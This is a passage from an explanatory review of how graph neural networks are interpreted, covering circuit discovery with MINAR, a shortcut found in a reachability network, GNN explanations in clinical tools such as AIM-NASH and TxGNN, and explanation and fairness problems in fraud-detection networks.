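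This shows that the direction affects the predicted strength of the storm. To test whether it represents a hurricane or something simpler, such as rotating air at certain latitudes, MacMillan and Ouellette checked whether the altered winds matched the altered pressure, as the physics of a hurricane requires. They matched for moderate changes, which suggests that the direction represents the storm as a whole. But the researchers acknowledge that GraphCast's later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change, in which case the match is weaker evidence about the direction itself.

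Other directions followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from the weather, but they did not intervene on these directions and say that they have shown only a correlation. A direction that follows some other seasonal change could also resemble sea ice. Some directions had little to do with the weather and followed the structure of the mesh, where some nodes have more and longer links than others. An untrained GraphCast also produced directions with daily and seasonal rhythms. In a visual comparison, most of these responded to particular regions, whereas those from the trained network looked more like weather.

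A dictionary can also change from one run to the next. A S and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same SynFlowNet data with different random seeds. Single runs produced impressive features, including separate ones for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. But the average cosine similarity between a direction and its closest match in another run was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of the directions had a match above 0.5. In a separate test, removing a single feature usually hurt the probe for one property much more than the others. This changed only the information available to the probes, so it did not test whether SynFlowNet would have designed different molecules.

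### MINAR: scoring every connection

Knowing that a direction affects the output does not show how the network computes it. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a network that each carry out a particular computation. It uses an idea similar to the one in the study that compared GNNExplainer with gradients, also led by Jesse He, but scores the connections between neurons instead of the edges of the input graph. He, Jenne and colleagues believe MINAR is the first automated search for circuits in GNNs.

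Activation patching tests a connection directly by removing it and running the network again. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an automated search for circuits in transformers. Testing each connection separately in a network with 18,240 connections takes 18,240 runs for every input. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of removing every connection at once. MINAR takes this method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which is also about transformers.

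The researcher prepares two versions of an input, a clean one and a corrupted one in which the information of interest is wrong. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the score is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi_j}$$

$z_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ on the clean input and $z_i'$ its value on the corrupted one. $L$ measures the difference between the network's two outputs, and the gradient estimates how much $L$ changes when $\psi_j$, the value of neuron $j$, changes slightly. A connection scores highly if the corruption changes the value at its start and the output is sensitive to the neuron at its end. If the corruption raises $z_i$ from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 1.2. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score all the connections.

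A gradient measured at a single point can be misleading when the network's response is curved or flat. A more careful version therefore averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the corrupted and the clean input. He and colleagues used 20 steps, which takes about 20 times as long.

GNNs pose a problem that does not arise in the same form with language models. A GNN applies the same weights at every node, so on a graph with 200 nodes each connection has 200 scores. Treating these as 200 separate connections would produce a different circuit for every graph. He and colleagues wanted one circuit that holds for all graphs, so they average over the set of nodes $V$:

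$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} (z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v})\,\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

The superscript $v$ marks a neuron's value at node $v$, and $L_v$ is the difference between the two outputs at that node. The program then averages the scores over many graphs and takes the absolute value of the result, so positive and negative scores can cancel. A connection that scores 0.6 on half of the nodes and −0.6 on the other half ends up with 0. The average also dilutes rare cases. In a fraud detector, a connection that scores 1 at a single suspicious account and 0 at 199 legitimate ones would receive only 0.005.

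Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave disconnected fragments that cannot run as a network. MINAR therefore builds the circuit from complete paths:

1. It takes the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all the paths from an input to an output that pass through this connection, it finds the one with the highest total score.
3. It adds the whole path to the circuit, then returns to the first step until it has done this a chosen number of times.

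Finding the best path is fast because the connections never form a loop. The resulting circuit is a working piece of the original network, so researchers can run it alone and compare its output with the full network's.

### Ten connections that compute a distance

He and colleagues tested MINAR on a GNN trained to find the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this problem by repeating one step:

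$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv})$$

Each node $v$ adds the edge length $w_{uv}$ to the current distance $d_u$ of each neighbour $u$ and keeps the smallest result. Suppose town A is 2 km from the source, town B is 7 km from it by the direct road, and A and B are 3 km apart. After one step, A has the value 2 and B has 7. After the next, B has 5, because the route through A is shorter.

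Message passing resembles this procedure. The GNN had two layers, for two steps of the algorithm, and took the minimum over the neighbours' messages. Training included an L1 penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. Earlier theoretical work had proved that this design, with a carefully chosen training set, must learn Bellman–Ford, and had predicted that the smallest solution would have ten weights. The training graphs had at most six nodes, while the 300 test graphs had up to 200. To corrupt the inputs, the researchers set every edge length to zero and swapped the values that mark the source and the other nodes.

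MINAR found a circuit of ten connections, as the theory predicted, out of the network's 18,240. On the test graphs, the circuit alone had a loss of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the whole network. The loss is the sum of the relative errors in a graph's distances, so the circuit was slightly more accurate. Without the ten connections, the loss rose to about 21,871. These tests changed the network itself, and they show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the network's performance. Networks trained from four other random starts contained circuits that worked in the same way but used different neurons.

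The result is weaker evidence for the scoring method than for the circuit. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights produced the same ten, probably because the L1 penalty had left few other important weights. One alternative, which used the gradient for each weight, needed 12 connections.

The penalty also made the network easier to read as training continued. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the network already did well on the test graphs, but its circuit still had 73 connections. That number fell to 31 after 2,000 passes and to ten by 3,000. In the 2023 study, by contrast, longer training had made neurons harder to describe. The two studies used different networks and measures of readability, but the comparison suggests that a developer who wants a readable network should penalise unnecessary weights and keep training after accuracy levels off.

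In another version, a node did not count among its own neighbours, so the network had to compare its own distance with the best one offered by its neighbours. The circuit grew to 17 connections. By reading the weights, the researchers found that it computes the minimum roughly as

$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the value from the neighbours is 7 and the node already has 5, the result is 7 − 2 = 5. If the value from the neighbours is 3, the result is 3 − 0 = 3. Here the researchers could state what the neurons do and check it with arithmetic, which they could not have done with a list of important edges.

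### A shortcut that a perfect score concealed

The same team then trained a network to do a second task at the same time, deciding whether a node can be reached from the source within two steps, regardless of edge lengths. The usual algorithm for this is breadth-first search, which starts at the source and marks its neighbours, then their neighbours. The network received a separate input feature for this task and had 100% accuracy on a large set of test graphs, many of them far bigger than any in its training data.

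MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432. It was almost the same as the shortest-path circuit and contained no separate search. The network computed reachability from its distance estimate:

$$\text{output} = -0.2927 \times h + 2.6463$$

The neuron $h$ holds the network's internal version of the distance. A positive output means "reachable", and the output falls to zero when $h$ is about 9.04. If $h$ is 4, the output is 1.48, a probability of about 81% that the node is reachable. If $h$ is 20, the probability is about 4%. Every node except the source starts at a distance of 1,000, and nodes that the network could not reach kept a very large distance, so the rule correctly classified them as unreachable.

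This is a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on the available data without doing the intended task. It should fail on a node that is one step from the source along a very long edge, because the node is reachable but its distance is large. The test graphs differed from the training graphs in size and shape, but evidently none exposed this error.

The finding supports inspection because even a demanding test had missed the problem. A tester without access to the weights could have found it by lengthening the edges without changing the links, but the perfect score gave her no reason to try. From the formula, she would know which change to make. He et al. do not report running this test, which would also have checked their reading of the circuit.

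Their evidence that the network depends on the circuit is strong but incomplete. Removing the circuit lowered the accuracy on reachability to 82.0%, the score the network would get by calling every node reachable. The circuit alone scored 98.3%, so the other connections must contribute to some of the remaining answers. A person affected by one of those answers could not rely on the circuit's 11 connections to explain it.

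### From small algorithms to real decisions

The researchers had several advantages in these experiments that an auditor would usually lack. The networks were small, the L1 penalty had removed most of the clutter, and the right algorithm was known in advance. He and colleagues could recognise the reachability circuit as a shortcut because they knew what a proper search looks like. Nobody has a correct algorithm for fraud or kidney failure, so an auditor could not check a circuit against one.

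They also tried MINAR on a harder case, one network trained on seven graph tasks. Its main part had 99,712 connections, and its test accuracy ranged from 36% on one task to 98% on another. Ranking connections by weight alone generally did worse than using gradient-based scores, which found circuits that reproduced much of the network's behaviour with a small fraction of the connections. Related tasks used many of the same connections. For example, the circuits for three algorithms that depend on edge lengths overlapped heavily. The circuits showed where the computation takes place and which tasks share it, but they were much larger than ten connections, and the researchers did not derive a formula for any of the seven tasks.

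Choosing the corrupted input also becomes harder. For shortest paths, the researchers knew that the source and the edge lengths mattered. For a fraud detector, they would first have to decide whether to corrupt the amounts, the dates, the ages of the accounts or the links between them. MINAR's published experiments change only features and leave the links in place, because the two versions of a graph have to match node by node and edge by edge. He and colleagues suggest that altering the links may suit tasks that depend only on structure, and a ring of accounts passing money around is one such structure.

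Researchers have inspected GNNs for molecules and weather more closely than GNNs with other practical uses. For molecules, the evidence is mainly correlational, including the neurons that match chemical groups in MUTAG and the probes and dictionaries for SynFlowNet. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) goes further into mechanisms, but it covers transformers, not GNNs. Among these examples, GraphCast is the only large GNN in which researchers changed an internal feature and saw the forecast change.

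Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one for each application, found no studies of the internal workings of GNNs used for fraud detection or as interatomic potentials, which predict the forces between atoms. A single search can miss relevant work, and a bank's private audit would not appear on arXiv. None of the networks described above scores patients or social-media accounts. The Reddit network comes closest because its nodes are users, but it classifies whole threads rather than individual users.

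## What do explanations of graph networks contribute to clinical decisions?

Regulators have accepted at least one GNN-based tool to help decide who enters a drug trial and whether the drug worked. Most other medical GNNs are still research prototypes. *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction* (Hashir, Asfand E Yar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 238 studies, many of which use graphs, and found little testing on outside data or on future patients. Explanations were often only a heat map or a highlighted piece of a molecule, with little connection to how clinicians think.

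### A liver-biopsy tool in drug trials

AIM-NASH, a program from the company PathAI, scores liver biopsies from people with a severe fatty liver disease called MASH (formerly NASH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified it for use in clinical trials in February 2025. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the scores come from GNNs. The US regulator, the FDA (2025), did not name the type of network when it announced its own qualification in December. But PathAI (2025) presents both decisions as covering the same product, now called AIM-MASH AI Assist, so the US version very probably uses GNNs too.

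The program first uses image networks to label every pixel of a scanned slide, for example as fat, inflammation or scar tissue. It then turns the labelled slide into a graph, from which GNNs predict four scores: fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), ballooning (swollen and damaged cells, 0–2) and fibrosis (scarring, 0–4).

Ten expert pathologists provided the scores for training the GNNs. Because pathologists often disagree, the GNNs also learned a separate bias for each of them:

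$$\text{score from pathologist } p = s(G) + b_p$$

Here $s(G)$ is the network's estimate for the slide's graph $G$, and $b_p$ is how far pathologist $p$ tends to score above or below it. In use, the program drops $b_p$ and reports only $s(G)$. This corrects for individual pathologists who are strict or lenient, but not for a mistake that all ten share.

MASH trials usually need several experts to score each biopsy. With AIM-NASH, one pathologist reviews the program's scores and accepts or rejects each one. The qualification covers only clinical trials, not routine diagnosis. The EMA's qualification applies only to the current version of the program and one scanner model.

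Both regulators based their decisions mainly on validation, much as London recommended. In one study of 607 biopsies, PathAI compared the program's unreviewed scores with those of an expert panel. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. PathAI also had three sites scan the same slides to see whether the program gave the same scores each time.

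| Feature | AIM-NASH and panel (kappa) | One pathologist and panel (kappa) | AIM-NASH across three sites (% agreement) | Pairs of pathologists (% agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.679 | 0.724 | 85.6 | 70.3 |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 84.7 | 45.3 |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 91.2 | 55.6 |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 86.8 | 61.5 |

The program agreed with the panel more closely than individual pathologists did on ballooning. On the other three features, it met the target of being no more than 0.1 worse. It was also much more consistent than the pathologists, although a program can repeat the same mistake.

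In a further study, pathologists reviewed the program's scores as they would in a trial. The study included over 1,400 biopsies and 13,000 readings, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*. Pathologists assisted by the program scored inflammation and ballooning more accurately than unaided pathologists, and they were no worse, within the agreed margin, at scoring fat and fibrosis.

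All these comparisons use expert consensus as the right answer. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a paper by the tool's developers, offers some evidence that does not depend on expert opinion. The tool's more detailed scores predicted how long patients with advanced fibrosis lived without their disease getting worse.

### What the pathologist sees

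AIM-NASH shows the pathologist coloured overlays that mark fat, inflammation, ballooning and fibrosis on the slide. The overlays come from the image networks, so they show what went into the graph but not which parts of the graph determined the GNN's score.

The overlays can still expose a mistake. If an overlay marks healthy tissue as scarring, the pathologist has reason to distrust the fibrosis score, because the GNN computes it from a graph of these labels. But if the labels look right and the score looks wrong, she cannot learn from the overlay how the GNN reached the score.

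PathAI tested the overlays on 160 small image frames per feature. Three pathologists judged whether the overlay captured enough of the feature in each frame. On average, they said it did in 97% of frames for fibrosis, 96% for fat, 94% for inflammation and 87% for ballooning. The protocol required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 85%, but for ballooning it was 83.3%. One pathologist accepted the ballooning overlay in only 72% of frames, while the other two accepted it in 96% and 94%. The three also often disagreed about whether a frame contained ballooning.

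The overlay study tested the labels' plausibility but not their faithfulness, because it compared them with expert opinion and did not measure their effect on the GNN's scores.

The review procedure also limits what the pathologist can correct. Under the workflow the EMA describes, she accepts a score within one point of her own and sends the slide to a second pathologist if the gap is two points. Many trials require a total of at least 4 for fat, inflammation and ballooning. Suppose the program gives 1 for each, and she would have given 2 for fat and 1 for the others. She accepts the program's total of 3, and the patient is kept out of the trial even though her own total would have been 4.

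Pathologists have very rarely rejected the program's scores so far, which could mean that the program is accurate or that pathologists defer to it. The EMA advises drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides scored mainly by the program and slides scored by people.

### Heart attacks on an electrocardiogram

*xGNN4MI* (Maurer, Hempel and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that locates heart attacks from a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG). Each lead records the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. The prototype cuts each lead's ten-second recording into 25 pieces, which become the 300 nodes of a graph. Edges connect related leads and successive pieces of the same lead. A five-layer graph convolutional network labels the ECG as normal or as showing damage to the front of the heart (anteroseptal) or its underside (inferior).

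The researchers used 4,148 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection, and the network labelled 78% of the test cases correctly. They then tried it on 673 people from SHIP, a population study in north-eastern Germany. It found 94% of the inferior heart attacks and 69% of the anterior ones, but recognised only 32% of the healthy people and labelled the rest as having had a heart attack. Their discussion gives the figure for healthy people as 24%, but the number of correct predictions they report, 425, fits 32%.

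Maurer and colleagues explained the network by running GNNExplainer and averaging the results for each diagnosis. For anteroseptal damage, leads V1, V2 and V3 scored highest, which fits the textbook advice to check V1 to V4. For inferior damage, the textbook leads are II, III and aVF, but III and aVR scored highest.

Maurer and colleagues suggest that aVR may matter because some research links it to cardiogenic shock, a dangerous complication. But the network learned to locate heart attacks, and its labels contained nothing about shock. A simpler possibility is that the mask highlighted aVR for information the network could also have found in lead II. ECG machines calculate aVR from leads I and II, and any two of the six limb leads determine the other four.

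The researchers also trained a network to sort ECGs into five broad diagnoses. Its explanations for anteroseptal heart attacks matched the textbook description less closely, highlighting leads III and aVR instead of V1 to V4.

Maurer and colleagues conclude that the network relies on physiologically meaningful features, but they report no test in which deleting the highlighted leads changes the prediction, so their evidence is only about plausibility. They also explained only correct predictions, which left out the roughly 160 healthy people in SHIP whom the network had misclassified, the kind of cases in which a doctor would most need an explanation. The average explanations looked similar in both datasets, although the network did far worse on healthy people in SHIP. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that plausible explanations do not guarantee that a network will work on new patients.

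### Hip replacements and the explanation clinicians preferred

In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared four explanation methods and asked clinicians to use them. Their network predicts from English primary-care records whether a patient will need a hip replacement within five years. The data came from 5,243 patients who had the operation and 5,243 who did not. In each patient's graph, the nodes are clinical codes, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and the edges record the days between visits. The network is related to GNNs, but it slides filters over the sequence of visits instead of using ordinary message passing.

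Two of the methods are versions of Grad-CAM that score whole visits. A third, fm-act, scores visits by how strongly the filters respond to them. The fourth, edge-act, scores edges by multiplying the filters with the patient's graph.

The researchers added random noise to the network's weights and measured how much each explanation changed. An explanation that stays the same when the network changes cannot describe the network faithfully. They also measured how much of the graph received a score of zero, because an explanation that leaves more out is easier to read. The table includes the main versions of each method.

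| Method | Average change after adding noise | Share of the graph scored zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.40 | 30 |
| Grad-CAM, absolute values | 2.16 | 0 |
| fm-act, most distinctive filter | 0.03 | 0 |
| edge-act, median of filters | 4.40 | 55 |
| edge-act, most distinctive filter | 15.89 | 51 |

Seven clinicians compared the four methods on five patients each. They chose fm-act as the easiest to read in 15 of 35 votes, more than any other method. The published example of fm-act uses the most distinctive filter, and this version hardly changed with noise in the weights. The clinicians may therefore have preferred the explanation that depended least on the network.

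Edge-act's results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Edge-act uses the filters but ignores the later layers, which combine the filters' responses into a prediction. Changing the filters therefore changes the explanation whether or not the predicted risk depends on the highlighted edges. Hancox and colleagues also checked whether explanations reacted to changes in a patient's codes, but they did not remove the highlighted codes to see whether the predicted risk changed. Their tests can expose some unfaithful explanations but cannot establish that the others are faithful.

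Six of the seven clinicians said the graphs helped them at least slightly to understand the model. Two thought the graphs would be useful for clinical decisions, three were neutral, and two found them somewhat useless. The clinicians considered the graphs too crowded for a short appointment, especially when a patient had a long history. One asked what high blood pressure had to do with hip replacement, and the explanation could not show how the two were related.

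The most common pattern among high-risk patients was a non-opioid painkiller followed by an anti-inflammatory drug. Hancox and colleagues suggest that such explanations could help with decisions about painkillers, but warn that the highlighted features may not be causes; patients probably take painkillers because their hip already hurts.

### Paths from a drug to a disease

TxGNN, which Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2024, ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, including many that have no treatment. It runs message passing over a large medical graph that links drugs, proteins, diseases and other entities. Its explainer learns which edges it can drop while preserving a prediction, then presents the remaining edges as paths. A path might lead from a drug to a protein it acts on, then to a disease that involves that protein.

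Huang and colleagues did test faithfulness. Keeping only the edges the explainer selected, about 15% of the total, barely reduced the network's accuracy, while removing them reduced it sharply. The selected edges were therefore close to sufficient and largely necessary, although, as usual in such tests, the altered graphs may have affected accuracy because they differed from the training data.

In a pilot study, 12 clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged whether the network's predictions were correct. They were more accurate and more confident when they could see the paths. But most of the predictions were correct, so an explanation that only made people more willing to agree would also have raised their accuracy. Many predictions also matched drugs that doctors in a large health system had already prescribed outside their approved uses. This is evidence that the predictions are sensible,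 but it does not show that the paths describe why the drugs work.

### From a highlighted brain region to a biomarker

In brain imaging, researchers sometimes use explanations to make claims about a disease. *Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Ali, Piana and colleagues, 2025) reviews 73 studies. Some make a graph of each brain, with regions as nodes and connections between them as edges. Others make one graph of many people and link those who are similar in age, sex or scan results.

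If a network classifies patients well, researchers may describe the regions an explanation highlights as biomarkers, or measurable signs of a disease. In 2022, for example, Houliang Zhou and colleagues used a version of Grad-CAM to rank brain regions in 755 people. They reported that the method had identified biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease and of mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia.

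Such findings are hard to confirm because many studies use data from the same people. Of the 73 studies in the review, 59 used the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and another seven used TADPOLE, a dataset drawn from ADNI. Two studies that highlight the same region may therefore have examined many of the same brains. Good results on ADNI also may not carry over to other data. One method scored 89.0% on ADNI when separating people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, but 67.2% on OASIS, another collection of brain scans.

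Some of the networks may also be too inaccurate for anyone to learn about the disease from them. Four of the studies used ADNI samples of 133 people, 99 with mild cognitive impairment and 34 with Alzheimer's. Their networks' accuracies were 69.4%, 77.2%, 78.5% and 86.7%. Labelling everyone as having mild cognitive impairment would be 74.4% accurate.

Calling a highlighted region a biomarker would require several kinds of evidence:

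- Altering the region's data changes the network's prediction, and networks trained from other random starts rely on the same region.
- The region also distinguishes patients in a group with no overlap with ADNI.
- The difference is not due to age, the type of scanner or movement during the scan.
- A direct measurement of the region predicts who will develop dementia, and does so better than existing tests alone.

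The EMA also uses the word "biomarker" for AIM-NASH scores, which are defined measurements that PathAI had compared with expert readings and repeated on different days and at different sites. A highlighted brain region is only a candidate for such testing.

### How explanations affect clinicians' judgement

Even a faithful explanation may not improve a clinician's decision. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial (*JAMA*, 2023). They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with a prediction from an AI model, and some participants also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray as an explanation. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models; one tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

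Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure.

| Model | Prediction only (percentage points) | Prediction and explanation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did not protect the clinicians from the biased model. The difference of about two points between the two results could easily be due to chance. A heat map that highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray should have been a warning, but most of the harm remained.

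A newer study looked at which explanations clinicians value. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, recruited nurses and physicians from two US health systems, 39 of whom completed the survey. The model predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw five invented cases based on real patients, with three types of explanation in random order:

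- An *attribution* gave each measurement a score for its contribution to the risk.
- A *counterfactual* showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the top 5% of risk.
- A *rule* listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group.

All three types of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. The explanations also changed which measurements participants considered most important. Attributions had the strongest effects, and nearly half of the participants wanted to see several types together.

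More trust in a model is an improvement only if it is warranted. The study could not test whether an explanation helps clinicians reject a false alarm, because all five patients were high-risk and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. The study's design may also have increased the explanations' influence, since the table of patient data showed only 13 of the model's 55 measurements, and each of those 13 appeared in at least one explanation.

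Neither study tested a GNN. The *JAMA* trial used heat maps on X-rays, and Brown and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network for data recorded over time. The *JAMA* trial's warning probably applies to GNNs too, because readers can overlook a bad explanation whatever kind of network produced it. Graphs could make this worse, because a doctor can see that a heat map has missed the lungs but may not know whether a chain of 40 clinical codes makes sense. However, a pharmacist can look up each step in one of TxGNN's paths. A useful trial would show clinicians correct and incorrect predictions from a GNN, with and without explanations, and measure how often they accept the correct ones and overrule the incorrect ones.

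## What do explanations contribute when people are judged by their connections?

An investigator who doubts a fraud score has mostly records to check, many of them about people other than the customer, whereas a doctor who doubts a risk score can examine the patient. The customer may also never see the explanation of the score.

### Who uses these networks, and who reads the explanations

The best-documented uses are in payments. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a GNN that researchers at ETH Zurich and eBay built to detect fraudulent transactions in online retail. In a talk of the same name, Rao reports that the team also tested the system on real payment data, where the largest graph had 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion edges. *SEFraud* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that its self-explaining network is in use at ICBC, China's largest bank. A false alarm can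 block a customer's payment or freeze an account, but in both cases the explanations go to the company's own staff, and neither team describes showing them to customers.

There is less evidence that GNNs are actually used to detect money laundering. Li and colleagues cite "graph-based" research on it, but that term also covers algorithms that are not neural networks. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) describes a PayPal platform that calculates features from the links between accounts and passes them to other risk models, but this does not require a GNN. In many countries, a bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering is not allowed to tell her, so she cannot receive an explanation.

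Payment companies also look for accounts that exist only to commit fraud. According to Li and colleagues, a GNN called SemiGNN detects fraudsters on Alipay, a Chinese payment service. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, a student dissertation by Hieu (2023), says that GEM, a model that connects accounts to the devices they use, performs well in Alipay's daily business. The 2018 paper that introduced GEM calls it a GNN. Li and colleagues and Hieu also cite *Friend or Faux* (2020), a study of fake accounts on social networks, but Li and colleagues describe it only as graph-based. If a program mistakes a genuine account for a bot and the owner loses it, she may lose her contacts and, if she sells through the account, her income.

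In credit, a flag can mean a refused loan. ICBC's graph contains customers and their debts, and its edges include loan guarantees and shared ownership of companies. The model flagged one customer for fraud mainly because her guarantor was a high-risk fraudster. The explanation also listed a long contract and a subprime loan. Li and colleagues concluded from these that she might be unable to repay, which is a reason to refuse a loan but not evidence of fraud.

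### Accurate on average, wrong about the person

Linked people tend to resemble one another, a pattern sociologists call homophily. This is one reason GNNs work, and it can make a GNN accurate on average even when its predictions about individuals depend on associates they did not choose.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. Of the 2,000 customers with a link to a known fraudster, 600 commit fraud themselves, compared with 400 of the other 98,000. The link is strong evidence, because 30% of customers with one commit fraud, compared with 0.4% of those without. But if the network flags everyone with such a link, 1,400 of the 2,000 people flagged are honest. The network still classifies 98.2% of all customers correctly. Flagging nobody would classify 99% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often the network's flags are wrong.

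An explanation does little to correct this. "This customer has a link to a known fraudster" would be a faithful explanation for all 2,000 flags, so it can't help an investigator separate the 600 from the 1,400. She needs evidence that differs between the two groups, such as what each payment was for. She also needs to check that the "known fraudster" really is one.

Some of the links in research datasets barely count as relationships. In the Amazon data that Li and colleagues used, two users share an edge if they gave the same star rating within a week. In the Yelp data, two reviews share an edge if they concern the same business and appeared in the same month. The labels are also doubtful. Users in the Amazon data count as fraudulent if other people found few of their reviews helpful. That measures unpopularity as much as dishonesty, so a network that predicts these labels well has not necessarily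 learned to recognise fraud.

The eBay network depends heavily on links by design. According to Hieu, only transactions start with their own features, and every other node starts with zeros. Apart from their type, everything the network can learn about these other nodes therefore comes from the transactions around them. If the graph includes delivery addresses, a new tenant could be judged by the previous tenant's transactions.

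### When a link stands in for a deleted attribute

Deleting a protected attribute, such as religion or ethnicity, from the customer records does not remove it from the graph, where a monthly payment to a mosque or a disability charity can still reveal it.

The same information can also be spread over many links that reveal nothing individually. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers, A and B, and 90% of each customer's links are within their own group. Investigators used to watch group B more closely, so 6% of its accounts carry a fraud label, compared with 2% in group A. The average share of a customer's neighbours who carry a fraud label is then

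$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 2.4\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 \times 6\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 5.6\%$$

A GNN whose score rises with this share will usually give a customer in group B a higher score than a customer in group A with the same income and payment history, even though group membership is not one of its inputs.

A faithful explanation would reveal the payment to the mosque. It would probably miss the second pattern, because no single edge has much effect on the score of a customer with 400 neighbours, and a list of her ten most important edges would look unremarkable. To detect that pattern, an auditor would have to compare scores and explanations between the two groups, which requires the attribute the bank deleted.

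Popoola and Sheppard give a condition that such a comparison could test:

$$P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ the protected attribute, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ the information relevant to the decision. The condition requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects should get the same kinds of explanation, whichever group they belong to. A model can violate it even if its decisions look fair. In Popoola and Sheppard's example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and the model accepts both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income.

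In a graph, it is hard to decide what counts as relevant. If a customer's neighbours count, the test compares only people with similar neighbours and misses the proxy in the example. If they don't, a network may fail the test for using a payment to a known fraudster, which most investigators would consider legitimate evidence.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because certification requires causal assumptions that can't be derived from the data. On this view, an explanation can give grounds for suspecting a bank of discrimination but can't show that the bank did not discriminate. Self-explaining networks do not solve the problem, since a developer could train one to give degenerate explanations that hide its use of a sensitive attribute.

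### What experts have checked

The eBay study by Rao and colleagues was an early attempt to test explanations of a GNN, produced by their own explainer, against the judgements of human annotators. They say the explanations can significantly assist business analysis. But agreement with annotators measures whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model. It also does not show that analysts with explanations catch more fraud or clear more honest customers.

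xFraud's explainer was GNNExplainer, which runs a new optimization for every case. Li and colleagues put the time at about 7 seconds per flagged fraudster in an industrial system, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for SEFraud. At those rates, explaining 10,000 flags would take more than 19 hours with GNNExplainer and 4 seconds with SEFraud.

SEFraud saves this time by computing the explanation as part of the prediction. It runs message passing over the graph, then uses two small networks to give a weight to every feature and every edge. A GNN makes the prediction from the reweighted graph, and the weights serve as the explanation. To make the weights informative, training adds a penalty for each labelled case:

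$$\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{CE}(y, p^+) - \mathrm{CE}(y, p^-) + 0.1\big)$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the true label, $p^+$ is the prediction with the learned weights, and $p^-$ is the prediction with the weights reversed. The penalty is based on the idea that reversing good weights should ruin the prediction, but it disappears after a much smaller change. If the network gives a real fraudster a 90% probability of fraud, the reversed weights only have to lower this to about 81%.

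Li and colleagues tested the system on four months of ICBC data, training it on one month and predicting the next. They report that it had an average AUC of 97% and found 98% of the fraud cases, but they do not report how many of its flags were false. If 1% of the roughly 86,000 nodes in a month were fraudulent and the system wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag about 840 fraudulent nodes and 1,700 honest ones.

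Links can also have had only a limited effect on these results. Each month's graph had about 18,000 links, which can connect at most 36,000 nodes. At least 50,000 nodes therefore had no links, so the network's output for them could depend only on their own features.

ICBC's experts examined the explanations for 100 randomly chosen nodes that the network had flagged, and found them logical and consistent with their knowledge of the business. In one case, the explanation listed shared ownership with a known fraudster, a poor behavioural score and a large overdue balance. An expert would probably find this convincing whether or not the network had relied on those facts. Li and colleagues report no comparison with random or deliberately wrong explanations, which would have shown how readily the experts accepted bad ones. The sample also left out everyone the network had cleared.

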